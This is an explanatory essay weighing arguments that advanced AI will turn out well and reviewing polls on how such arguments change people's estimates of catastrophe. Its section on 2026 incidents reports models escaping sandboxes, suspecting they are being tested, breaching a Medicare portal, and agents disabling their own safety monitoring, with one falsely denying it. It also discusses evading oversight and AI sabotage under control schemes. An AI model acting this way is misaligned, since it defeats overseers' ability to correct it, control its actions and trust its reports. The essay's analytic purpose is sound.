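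*AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) describes a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Three quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted money from an AI super PAC, and a quarter said they would switch parties for one who took a strong stand against AI companies and data centres. The survey came from Guardrails Action, which campaigns against the industry's influence and so also has an interest in what people believe. Respondents may not vote the way they told the pollster they would, because on election day they would have to know about the donation and care about it more than about everything else on the ballot. Landymore claims that the spending was "backfiring", but supporting that would require evidence from votes.

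Even if the survey is accurate, it measures distrust of the funder. Anthropic's millions also come from the AI industry, so a voter who distrusts all such money rejects both the side that warns of catastrophe and the side that plays it down. Her reaction doesn't show whether she finds either side's arguments convincing.

The funder should matter more when the listener has to take more on trust. Suppose Dana reads an article arguing that AI will probably stay under human control, and then learns that Leading the Future paid for it. The funding doesn't weaken a calculation that she can check herself, but it gives her good reason to doubt a safety test that only an AI company could run. She should also wonder what the article left out, because a funder can mislead her by choosing which true things to mention. Researchers could separate these reactions by giving people the same article under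 different funders' names and asking both how good the arguments are and how likely a catastrophe is.

When outsiders can't check a claim, they need a competent source with no stake in the answer. The public seems to want one: in a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Amodei's outside evaluators are supposed to fill that role, with the access of an employee but without the company's commercial motives. Karpf doubts that they would stay independent. If the companies paid them well, they would depend on the companies, and if they earned a fifth as much as the engineers they work beside, they would eventually apply for those engineers' jobs. He thinks such monitors work in banking only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

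Worried people can be hard to reassure even when they accept that a speaker is sincere. Amodei returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and says the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) was frustrated that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz is one unusually well-informed reader, but his complaint fits the medical evidence that explanation helps more reliably than comfort. Amodei's message also gives a greater sense of efficacy to an engineer or a senator, whose choices could change the risk, than to a schoolteacher like Dana.

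## The main arguments that advanced AI will turn out well

People who expect AI to turn out well are usually responding to a particular argument for catastrophe. Its best-known defenders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence in the near future would almost certainly cause human extinction, according to *IABIED Book Review*. They claim that developers can't reliably choose such an AI's goals, and they argue in *Are you just pessimistic?* that most of its possible goals would be bad for us.

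Showing that one step of the argument for doom may fail is enough to lower someone's p(doom). In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace lists gaps in the case, though she warns that a gap is "not necessarily unfillable". Seven arguments for a good outcome come up often. They address different worries, so Dana's crux (the question whose answer would change her probability) may differ from Marc's.

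### Can developers give an AI human values?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1% in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023). They start with how companies make a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model contains billions of numbers called weights. During training, a program has the model predict human writing and calculates how to change each weight to improve the prediction slightly. Later, people rate the model's answers, and the program adjusts the weights to favour the answers they like.

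Developers have much more precise tools for shaping a model than parents have for shaping a child. Parents can praise or punish a child, but they can't change whatever in her brain made her lie. Developers can do something close to that with a model, and they can also wipe its memory and repeat a test thousands of times.

One argument is that an AI will already share human values by the time it is capable of destroying humanity. This rests on two premises. The first is that a model picks up human values long before it could overthrow a government, because people write about right and wrong constantly. The second is that developers can get the model to act on those values, because they can adjust every weight. Gyges adds in *Against Doom & Pause AI* that ten years ago nobody could convey to a computer what they meant and wanted, and that by 2026 people could.

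In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, Soares objected that an AI can know what people want without caring about it. Evolution shaped humans to have children, but they invented birth control and use it knowing what it does. Squirrels haven't invented it, but that isn't evidence that much cleverer squirrels wouldn't. In the same way, good behaviour from an AI that has no chance of taking over is weak evidence of how an AI that had a chance would behave. Scientists usually learn from the failure of their first theories, but Soares thinks a mistake about the first AI able to overpower humanity would leave nobody to learn from it.

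Pope replied that Soares had only skimmed the essay and misread it. He and Belrose had argued that a model can easily build human values into its decisions, not just know them. He also thinks evolution works too differently from machine learning for us to predict the results of one from the other. His reply shows that the essay didn't confuse knowing human values with being motivated by them. But it doesn't settle whether motives that look good in training will survive once the AI has new opportunities, which is the central question for Soares.

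Another weakness of training a model on people's ratings of its answers is that it can learn the raters' moral errors. Max Harms argues in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that if slaveholders had rated a model's answers, it would have learned to defend slavery. The model can also learn to flatter the raters, because it is trained on their approval.

Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, accepts for the sake of argument that the technical problem is easy, but still expects someone to build an AI that single-mindedly pursues a goal, because they want to win a war, get rich, or see what happens. He also expects the most powerful future AI to learn continually, as a brain does, so that tests of it would soon be out of date. In the comments, Belrose denied that her and Pope's argument depends on today's kind of model, and said developers could let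 an AI keep learning during the tests and observe how it changes. This answers his point about testing, but careless or malicious builders are still a danger even if safe methods exist.

### Fixing errors while they are small

Aircraft became safer as investigators studied crashes and engineers fixed the causes. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, argued in 2020 that AI could become safer in a similar way if it became more capable gradually and if flaws that would be disastrous in a powerful system also appeared in weaker ones. People would then see a flaw do limited damage first, and they would presumably stop building systems that kept failing in the same frightening way. That would give them time to fix the flaw before it could kill everyone.

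The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave the main reason for doubt in a 2021 report on AI risk. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. As it gets better at predicting what people will notice, they will see fewer failures, even if no one has fixed the problem. Developers could therefore stop seeing warning signs just as the systems become dangerous.

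Optimists can answer that an AI would have to judge its chances very well to stay hidden until it was sure to win. If progress is gradual, some system will probably try too early. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whose estimates Harms criticises, expects such near misses. He thinks that if safety methods failed, people would still have a 60% chance of catching an AI doing something terrible and shutting it down. But this depends on having time between one generation of AI and the next, and Amodei reported in a September 2026 essay that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors.

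### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform society over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which factories took about 40 years to exploit fully because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Hospitals also have reason to be careful, because one tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate when its maker tested it but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals.

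"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI can transform or endanger society only as people come to rely on it for important work. That happens slowly however capable the AI is, because organisations have to rearrange their work, satisfy regulators and learn what they can trust AI to do. The paper concludes that society will have decades to adapt and keep control.

A worried person can reply that an AI that escapes control doesn't have to wait for customers to adopt it, as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face showed. An AI company can also use its own systems for research long before hospitals or factories trust them.

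An AI that can hack a company is still far from able to rule the world. The neuroscientist Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, so it would have reason to preserve us until machines ran the whole economy. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues doubt that this dependence would protect anyone for long, because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets and persuade or deceive people into giving it what it needed.

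Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Yudkowsky about how much power intelligence brings by itself, and they think it brings much less than he does. Their argument should help Dana most if she fears that AI will take over jobs and institutions before anyone can adapt, and less if she fears one system breaking out of a laboratory.

### Will people act on warnings?

The psychologist Steven Pinker answered the threat of an all-powerful, malevolent computer with "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and switch it off. He has since said that AI could threaten humanity's existence, though mainly through misuse.

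Swoboda and colleagues turned remarks like these into a formal argument. They argue that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had built it, given up control of the resources it runs on, automated the whole economy, given it access to weapons and lost the ability to shut it down. People could intervene at each of these checkpoints, so they can prevent the catastrophe.

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion is only that people *can* prevent a catastrophe, and lowering p(doom) requires showing that they probably will. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that most of the checkpoints come after someone has built the superintelligence, when it might be able to manipulate the people guarding them. That makes the decision whether to build it the most important one.

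History gives some reason to expect people to respond to warnings about AI. After several nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States built fewer reactors. Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people expected in 1950, and scientists have held back from cloning humans. Carlsmith mentions these cases but gives climate change as a counterexample. A scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and scientists were approaching a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem has continued to grow. Companies that take AI warnings seriously may also lose business to rivals that don't.

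Climate change may be a misleading comparison for AI risk, because its harm builds up slowly and comes from billions of people. An AI accident could be sudden and easy to trace to one company. Gyges counts about five companies doing the most advanced research, all of which need enormous computing power, so governments at least know which companies to watch.

Yudkowsky and Soares also believe humanity can stop, and this is their main hope. Harms, who works at the institute Yudkowsky founded, objects to people who say "we might stop, so my p(doom) is low", because he thinks a single number hides that the danger depends on what people choose to do.

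### Using AI to control AI

Belrose and Pope expect AI to remain controllable as it becomes more capable, because "each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next". They argue that people can control AI that is roughly as capable as they are. That AI can do safety research and supervise a slightly more capable successor, which can do the same for the next. Repeating this process would keep even vastly superhuman AI under control.

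Whether this works depends on how often handovers fail. If each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that control survives is about 90% after 10 handovers (0.99¹⁰) and about 61% after 50. But if each generation halves the chance of failure, the chances are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which never add up to more than 2%. Optimists in effect expect the chance of failure to shrink, while pessimists expect it to grow as the systems become harder to understand.

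One commenter on Byrnes's essay accepted the argument only if each generation of AI shares its makers' goals. Developers might instead contain an AI that doesn't share their goals and still get useful work out of it. Such an AI could do honest research while people could check it, then sabotage the work once they couldn't. The same commenter thought that AI with exactly human abilities would still carry a substantial risk, perhaps 15%, because companies would run huge numbers of copies at high speed.

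Another commenter pointed out that AI speeds up dangerous research along with safety research. If safety researchers are behind, doubling everyone's speed doesn't help them. The reply was that finding a lasting safety method may take less work than building an uncontrollable AI, in which case faster research could deliver the method first. Nobody knows which takes more work, so this argument gives a reason for hope but hardly supports a p(doom) of 1%.

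### What the incidents and tests of 2026 add

Most of these arguments were written before AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had caused much trouble. By the end of 2026, there was direct evidence about how these agents behave.

The most reassuring result came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that a program isn't supposed to leave. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. A fall that large supports the claims that developers can shape a model's behaviour and correct faults between generations.

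But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend) in 96% of cases. In the worst case, a model that behaved perfectly whenever it had this thought, and was otherwise as reckless as Mythos 5, would leave the sandbox in about 1.6% of scenarios (0.04 × 39%). That is lower than the rate Anthropic measured for Mythos 5.2.

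The two figures show that we can't tell from a low score whether a model is well behaved or recognises tests. They don't show that Mythos 5.2 is hiding anything, because they come from different tests and a model can suspect a test without changing what it does. The difficulty of interpreting low scores most weakens the argument from fixing errors early, which relies on faults being visible. It also applies to AI that supervises AI, since the supervisor has to pass the same kind of test.

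Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In the most prominent case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The damage was small and people found out, as those who expect early warnings predicted. However, the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is a long delay for anyone counting on governments to respond. The breach also shows that an agent can reach a public institution that never chose to adopt it, so slow adoption is only partial protection.

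On October 20, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. These cases count against the claim that AI is easy to control, and against relying on AI to guard AI. They don't show how common such behaviour is, because a count of incidents doesn't give a rate, and a company that looks harder will find more incidents.

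OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This is the best evidence of the year that a company will give up a release because of a warning. It also weakens Pope's argument from 2023, when he said that each new OpenAI model had been better aligned than the last and that he saw no strong reason for the trend to reverse suddenly.

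OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to the company's own report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra but showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. So OpenAI responded to the warning, but it is harder to say whether it fixed the problem.

### Multiplying the steps

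Some people find comfort in the number of things that have to go wrong. If a catastrophe requires several steps, and each is uncertain, then all of them together are less likely than any one of them. Carlsmith's 2021 report, written when he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known calculation of this kind. He considered AI that can plan, understands how power would help it, and outperforms the best humans at tasks such as science or hacking. He then gave six steps by which such AI could cause a catastrophe by 2070, estimating the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

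0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The table shows how the 5% changes if one factor moves by 10 percentage points and the others stay the same.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate (%) | Result if 10 points lower (%) | Result if 10 points higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI at a feasible cost | 65 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
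| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95 | 4.6 | 5.4 (at 100%) |

No single change makes much difference, but several together do. Raising each of the first five factors by 10 points gives 12%, and lowering each by 10 points gives 1.8%. Two people who disagree slightly about each step can therefore differ almost sevenfold in their p(doom). Carlsmith's low and high estimates gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

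In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. This covers only the risk from AI that seeks power for itself, so the risk from people using AI to do terrible things would be additional. He has since joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

The calculation also becomes less comforting as its steps come true. A reader in 2026 might think it almost certain that people can build such AI and want to. If she raises the first two factors to 95% each and leaves the rest unchanged, the result is 9%, even though she is no more pessimistic about safety than Carlsmith was in 2021.

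Most of the other arguments for a good outcome are reasons to lower one of these factors. If developers can easily give AI human values, the third factor is smaller. If people catch errors early or respond to warnings, the fourth and fifth are smaller. Someone who has already lowered the factors for those reasons shouldn't also lower the total just because there are six factors.

### Does splitting a claim into steps bias the answer?

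Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, argues that multiplying the probabilities of a series of stages can make almost anything look unlikely. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of passing each. After Trump had passed four, the method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Trump won the nomination.

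Yudkowsky thinks people make three mistakes when they estimate the probability of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it. They don't adjust the probabilities of later steps enough when they assume the earlier ones have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid assigning very high probabilities, so each extra step lowers the final estimate too much.

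The first mistake can be large. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to make safe. If it is hard, each of three steps towards catastrophe has an 80% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Averaged over both possibilities, each step has a 45% chance, and multiplying the three gives 9%. The right answer is 26%:

0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.26

The 9% is too low because the first step, if it happens, is strong evidence that AI is hard to make safe. The second step then has a 72% chance and the third 79%. Carlsmith used conditional probabilities like these, but he acknowledged that it is difficult to imagine the earlier steps vividly enough.

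A newer estimate drew the same dispute. Bentham's Bulldog listed five ways humanity could escape an AI takeover and gave the probability of each. People might never build superintelligence (10%), ordinary training might make it safe (70%), better methods might make it safe (70%), a near miss might lead to a shutdown (60%), or the AI might be unable to defeat humanity (20%). Multiplying the chances that each one fails gives a 2.6% risk of takeover (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8). He said he had been careful to make each step conditional on the ones before. Harms replied that he had still settled for vague middling numbers and left out other routes to disaster, such as a gradual loss of influence to AI. Bentham's Bulldog had counted deliberate misuse separately, at 8%, so even his optimistic view left a substantial risk.

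The direction of the bias depends on which outcome one splits into steps. Harms imagines someone who says humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, gives each year a 99% chance, and ends up with a 63% chance of extinction. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk"*, complained that Carlsmith asked what it would take to suffer a catastrophe, when he could have asked what it would take to reach a state where one was extremely unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and treat a good future as the unlikely outcome, because an AI could aim for so many other things.

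TFD points out in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* that someone who lists many routes to disaster and slightly overestimates the probability of each will get a total that is far too high. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) Yudkowsky had criticised, replied that he had used conditional probabilities and wanted more examples before anyone called his method a fallacy. Carlsmith thinks that not splitting a claim into steps can hide how many things it requires. He reworked his own argument with three steps and again got about 5%, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in six.

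So the number of steps is not in itself a reason for comfort. The calculation can show someone like Dana which factor she and Marc disagree about. It may also persuade her that near-certainty is unjustified without persuading her that she is safe. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, for example, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's case for putting its probability above 98%.

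### Earlier predictions of doom

People have predicted the end of the world many times and been wrong, so if forecasts of AI doom are of the same kind, we should discount them too. Gyges applies a more specific version of this argument to Yudkowsky and his allies. Before 2022, they often discussed the possibility that a single AI in someone's basement would rapidly make itself superintelligent. Modern AI needs so much electricity and computing power that this now looks impossible without very different technology. Gyges also thinks human values turned out to be fairly easy to convey to a language model, and complains that neither surprise changed the pessimists' conclusion.

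Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, makes a similar complaint in an essay reproduced in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, since its critics say its work will destroy the world.

The general record of failed predictions of doom is weak evidence, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of extinction. Suppose humanity had faced ten separate dangers, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone. It would have had a 35% chance of surviving them all, and the survivors would have seen all ten predictions of doom fail. They could learn more by counting disasters that killed many people but not everyone, or that nearly happened. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't habitually predict doom. They say they are more optimistic than most people about nuclear power and biotechnology, and less worried about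 nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios.

The specific version of the argument is stronger. Someone who expected superintelligence to emerge from a computer in a basement should be less worried now, at least about that route. Gyges concedes that future AI might need much less energy, which would make very rapid self-improvement a concern again. Such improvement could also happen in a large company's data centre, where energy is less of an obstacle. On values, Soares replies that nobody doubted an AI could work out what people want.

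A fair count of predictions would include the warnings that came true. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that more capable systems would get better at working out which behaviour people were looking for, and the models of 2026 often suspect that they are being tested. Some optimistic predictions have failed too, such as Pope's expectation of steady improvement. Both sides would be easier to judge if they said in advance what would change their minds. Gyges does this, saying it would be a reason to worry more if any of the technical arguments proved badly wrong for the most advanced systems.

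### Why great benefits don't lower p(doom)

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is the best-known description of what AI could achieve. He thinks powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. It might defeat most diseases, greatly reduce mental illness and help poor countries grow much faster. The essay describes a world in which everything goes right, and he still warns that it might not.

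Such benefits are a reason to want AI, but they don't make a catastrophe less likely. If Dana gives a 15% chance of catastrophe and then reads that AI may cure cancer, she has learned how good the future could be if there is no catastrophe. She may reasonably feel more hopeful or more willing to accept the risk, but it would be a mistake to lower her p(doom).

The benefits do affect when someone would want AI to arrive. Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, has more recently pointed out that everyone alive will die within decades anyway if nothing changes. "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies," he writes in a passage that Gyges quotes.

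Suppose that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing, that building it now carries a 15% risk of killing everyone, and that ten more years of safety research would halve that risk to 7.5%. If companies build it now, Dana, who is 40, and her grandmother each have an 85% chance of reaching the cure. If companies wait, Dana's chance rises to 90%, because she has about a 97% chance of living another ten years (0.97 × 0.925). Her grandmother's chance falls to 19%, because she has only a 20% chance of living that long. If each thinks only of herself, Dana should want to wait and her grandmother should want to hurry, even though they agree about the danger. Anyone who also cares about future generations has a much stronger reason to wait, because extinction would prevent all of those people from ever living.

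Large benefits may even make a catastrophe more likely, because they give companies and governments a stronger incentive to build powerful AI before they know how to control it. Strong incentives to build such AI are the second of Carlsmith's six steps.

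## How arguments and counterarguments move the general public

Researchers who test arguments about AI catastrophe usually give people a reason to worry and measure whether their p(doom) rises. Almost all of the participants have come from the general public. Arguments for a good outcome have mostly appeared in these experiments as objections printed below a warning. In one small poll, the objections seem to have been more persuasive than the warnings.

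### A poll that went the wrong way

In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young wrote up ten arguments that AI threatens humanity. They polled Americans to see whether the arguments they considered weakest would also leave the public unmoved. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the largest.

Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if developed, would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. Each then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

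In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments. One argument, as AI Impacts published it, is that humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, so an AI that is better at both will dominate humans. One counterargument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to have dominated them. Another is that powerful countries may control weaker ones but don't wipe them out.

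Of 40 people who read an argument with its counterarguments, 21 lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. Many of those who lowered it had just called the argument fairly compelling. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if people who changed their answer were equally likely to go up or down, a split this uneven would happen only about once in 80 such polls.

Grace and Young then removed the counterarguments, and p(doom) rose overall. In the largest poll, of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. This rise is uncertain, since a gap this large between the shares who raised and lowered their estimates would arise by chance about one time in 14.

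Grace thinks the counterarguments explain the difference between the polls. She may well be right, but she showed the counterarguments to one group and left them out for later groups, rather than assigning people at random. The result is also more extreme than O'Keefe's research on two-sided messages would predict, since the people who saw the counterarguments ended up less convinced than before they read anything.

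One possible reason is that most people already knew the case for fearing AI from films and the news, so only the counterarguments were new to them. Another is that a list of objections makes any claim look doubtful, even if the objections are weak. Someone commenting on the results suggested printing a reply under each counterargument, which would help to distinguish these explanations. The distinction matters for a worried audience because people who have read a lot about AI have often seen both the objections and the replies. The line about elephants and beetles might therefore have no effect on Dana's p(doom), even if it lowers that of someone new to the debate.

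Grace and Young didn't report separate results for people who were already worried.

### Compelling but not persuasive

The largest poll also included a control argument, which it presented, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. The control's only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising p(doom) and third from the top at being compelling.

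Some participants may have meant that the argument was a good one about music. People's ratings of an argument are a poor guide to whether it changes their minds. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. Anyone who tests reassuring messages by asking "Did you find this convincing?" could easily pick the wrong message.

The arguments that raised p(doom) most were that AI might give some people the power to impose a future others would hate, that it might speed up the invention of catastrophic weapons, and that it might make events move too fast for anyone to control. Arguments about AI as a rival with its own goals came next. If that order is right, showing that developers can give AI human values wouldn't address much of what alarms the public, because people with human values could still use AI to do terrible things. But each argument had only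 about 45 readers, and most of them didn't change their answer, so another poll might produce a different order.

### Why expert opinion lowered people's estimates

The argument from expert opinion did worst, and people seem to have lowered their estimates after reading it. This surprised Grace, because people who want others to take AI risk seriously often cite worried experts.

According to the argument, experts assign a substantial probability, such as 5%, to human extinction. But the participants' own estimates had a median of 11% and an average of 24%, which was higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Most participants therefore learned that the experts were less pessimistic than they were.

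Another commenter on the results explained the fall by anchoring, the pull of a number just seen on the number a person then gives. Suppose that everyone moves a fifth of the way from their own estimate towards 5%:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.2 × (5% − old estimate)

If everyone moved a fifth of the way towards 5%, a person at the median would go from 11% to 9.8%, and the group's average would fall from 24% to 20.2%. Someone who started at 1% would rise to 1.8%. The fifth is an invented figure, but any move towards 5% would lower the average. In the version of the argument on AI Impacts' website, the experts' figure is 0.4% to 5%, which would lower most people's estimates further.

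These participants may have been acting rationally, since someone who knows little about AI has good reason to move towards the experts' figure. But they may have been anchoring, which also happens with numbers people know to be irrelevant. To tell the two apart, researchers could give some readers the same text without a number, and others a number they had just watched a computer pick at random.

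Whichever explanation is right, the same figure can reassure one person and alarm another. Dana, whose p(doom) is 15%, might be somewhat reassured to hear that a typical expert says 5%. A colleague who had never thought about extinction could be horrified by that number. Someone who wants to reassure people with an expert estimate should first find out what those people already believe.

### Sliders, buttons and odds

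Participants in the AI Impacts polls gave their probabilities by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range. Those who used buttons started with substantially lower estimates. Young thinks this is because the buttons for "<1%" and "1–5%" led people to see such low answers as acceptable.

People who used a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice, so some apparent persuasion is just imprecision. Buttons should instead hide some real changes. If one button covers 5% to 25%, the poll records no change when a person's estimate rises from 6% to 24%. But Grace was surprised to find that people changed their answers about as often with buttons as when they typed a number.

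Asking for odds instead of percentages has an even larger effect. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a public survey of college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, which ran alongside a forecasting tournament in 2022. The median respondent gave a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of other odds, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning. Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than 2%.

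Nobody had given the respondents a reason to think AI was safer. Asking for percentages may draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99, while the lightning example may have drawn them towards very low probabilities. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask for odds with more ordinary examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five, or ask for percentages after giving the chance of death by lightning as 0.0003%.

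The medians cover everyone in the survey, worried or not. People with a settled estimate would probably be less affected by how the question is asked, but many members of the public don't seem to have one. The 1.3-point rise after reading an argument is tiny compared with the effect of how the question is asked. Someone who wanted to make the public look far less worried could do so just by asking for odds, without reassuring any of the respondents.

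### An evening at Harvard

Longer and livelier arguments may have more effect than a few printed lines. At Harvard on March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spent about 13 minutes summarising the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave on their phones before and after the event.

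The average p(doom) rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 didn't change. People who said they had known less about the subject tended to change their estimates more.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up (%) | Moved down (%) | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 10 | +10 |
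| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 20 | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about the subject before. The changes in points are approximate because people chose among seven ranges and the researchers used the midpoint of each. Someone who moved from 39% to 41% would count as moving from 30% to 50%.

The familiarity groups started with similar estimates, so newcomers' estimates didn't rise more just because they had more room to. But people rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. Someone who found the talk eye-opening may have decided she had known little before, which would exaggerate the pattern in the table.

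The study had no control group, and the speaker, Soares, co-wrote it and leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on this issue. The survey's anonymity only partly guards against demand effects. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the reported average rise is too high.

During the conversation, Kestin asked whether learning from human writing might make language models easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, which is one of the main arguments for a good outcome. Kestin and Soares suggest that this argument may have appealed most to the self-described experts, the only group in which nobody's estimate rose. But there were only ten of them, and only two lowered their estimates. Nobody asked those two why, so they may have been responding to something else.

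Counterarguments came up both at Harvard and in the first AI Impacts poll, but at Harvard p(doom) rose. An obvious difference is that Soares was at the Harvard event to answer them. This fits the research on two-sided messages, but it is weak evidence because the audiences and formats differed in many other ways.

People answering the survey question also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference, so anyone who left the hall newly confident that governments would step in could not express that in their answer.

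Before the talk began, 57% of these attendees already put the risk at 40% or more. Kestin and Soares found no significant link between people's starting estimates and whether they changed their answer. This is the closest any of these studies comes to analyzing worried people separately, but the survey didn't ask whether anyone was distressed, and the main speaker was trying to convince people that the danger was real.

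### Does the effect last?

The best evidence on how long such changes last is an older experiment, described in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. In 2016, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog to read one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their birth date. Four of the essays, including one by Alexander, argued that AI was dangerous. The fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a computer simulation.

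Across the whole sample, concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. People who read any of the four AI essays were more concerned afterward than those who read the placebo, and the differences between the four essays were too small to distinguish from chance. A month later, about two thirds of the effect remained.

Alexander guarded against anchoring more carefully than most. He asked only half of the participants for their opinion beforehand, in case people stuck to their first answer or deliberately raised it to please him. Both halves had similar results. But as a commenter pointed out, readers who liked the blog may have agreed with an essay out of politeness, and the placebo couldn't rule that out because it wasn't about AI. About a third of the 3,627 participants didn't return for the follow-up.

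Unlike in the Harvard audience, newcomers in this audience didn't clearly change their views more than others did. The 38% who knew only a little about AI risk moved by 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 overall, but that difference could be due to chance. Few people were really new to the subject, since only about 2% had never heard of the debate.

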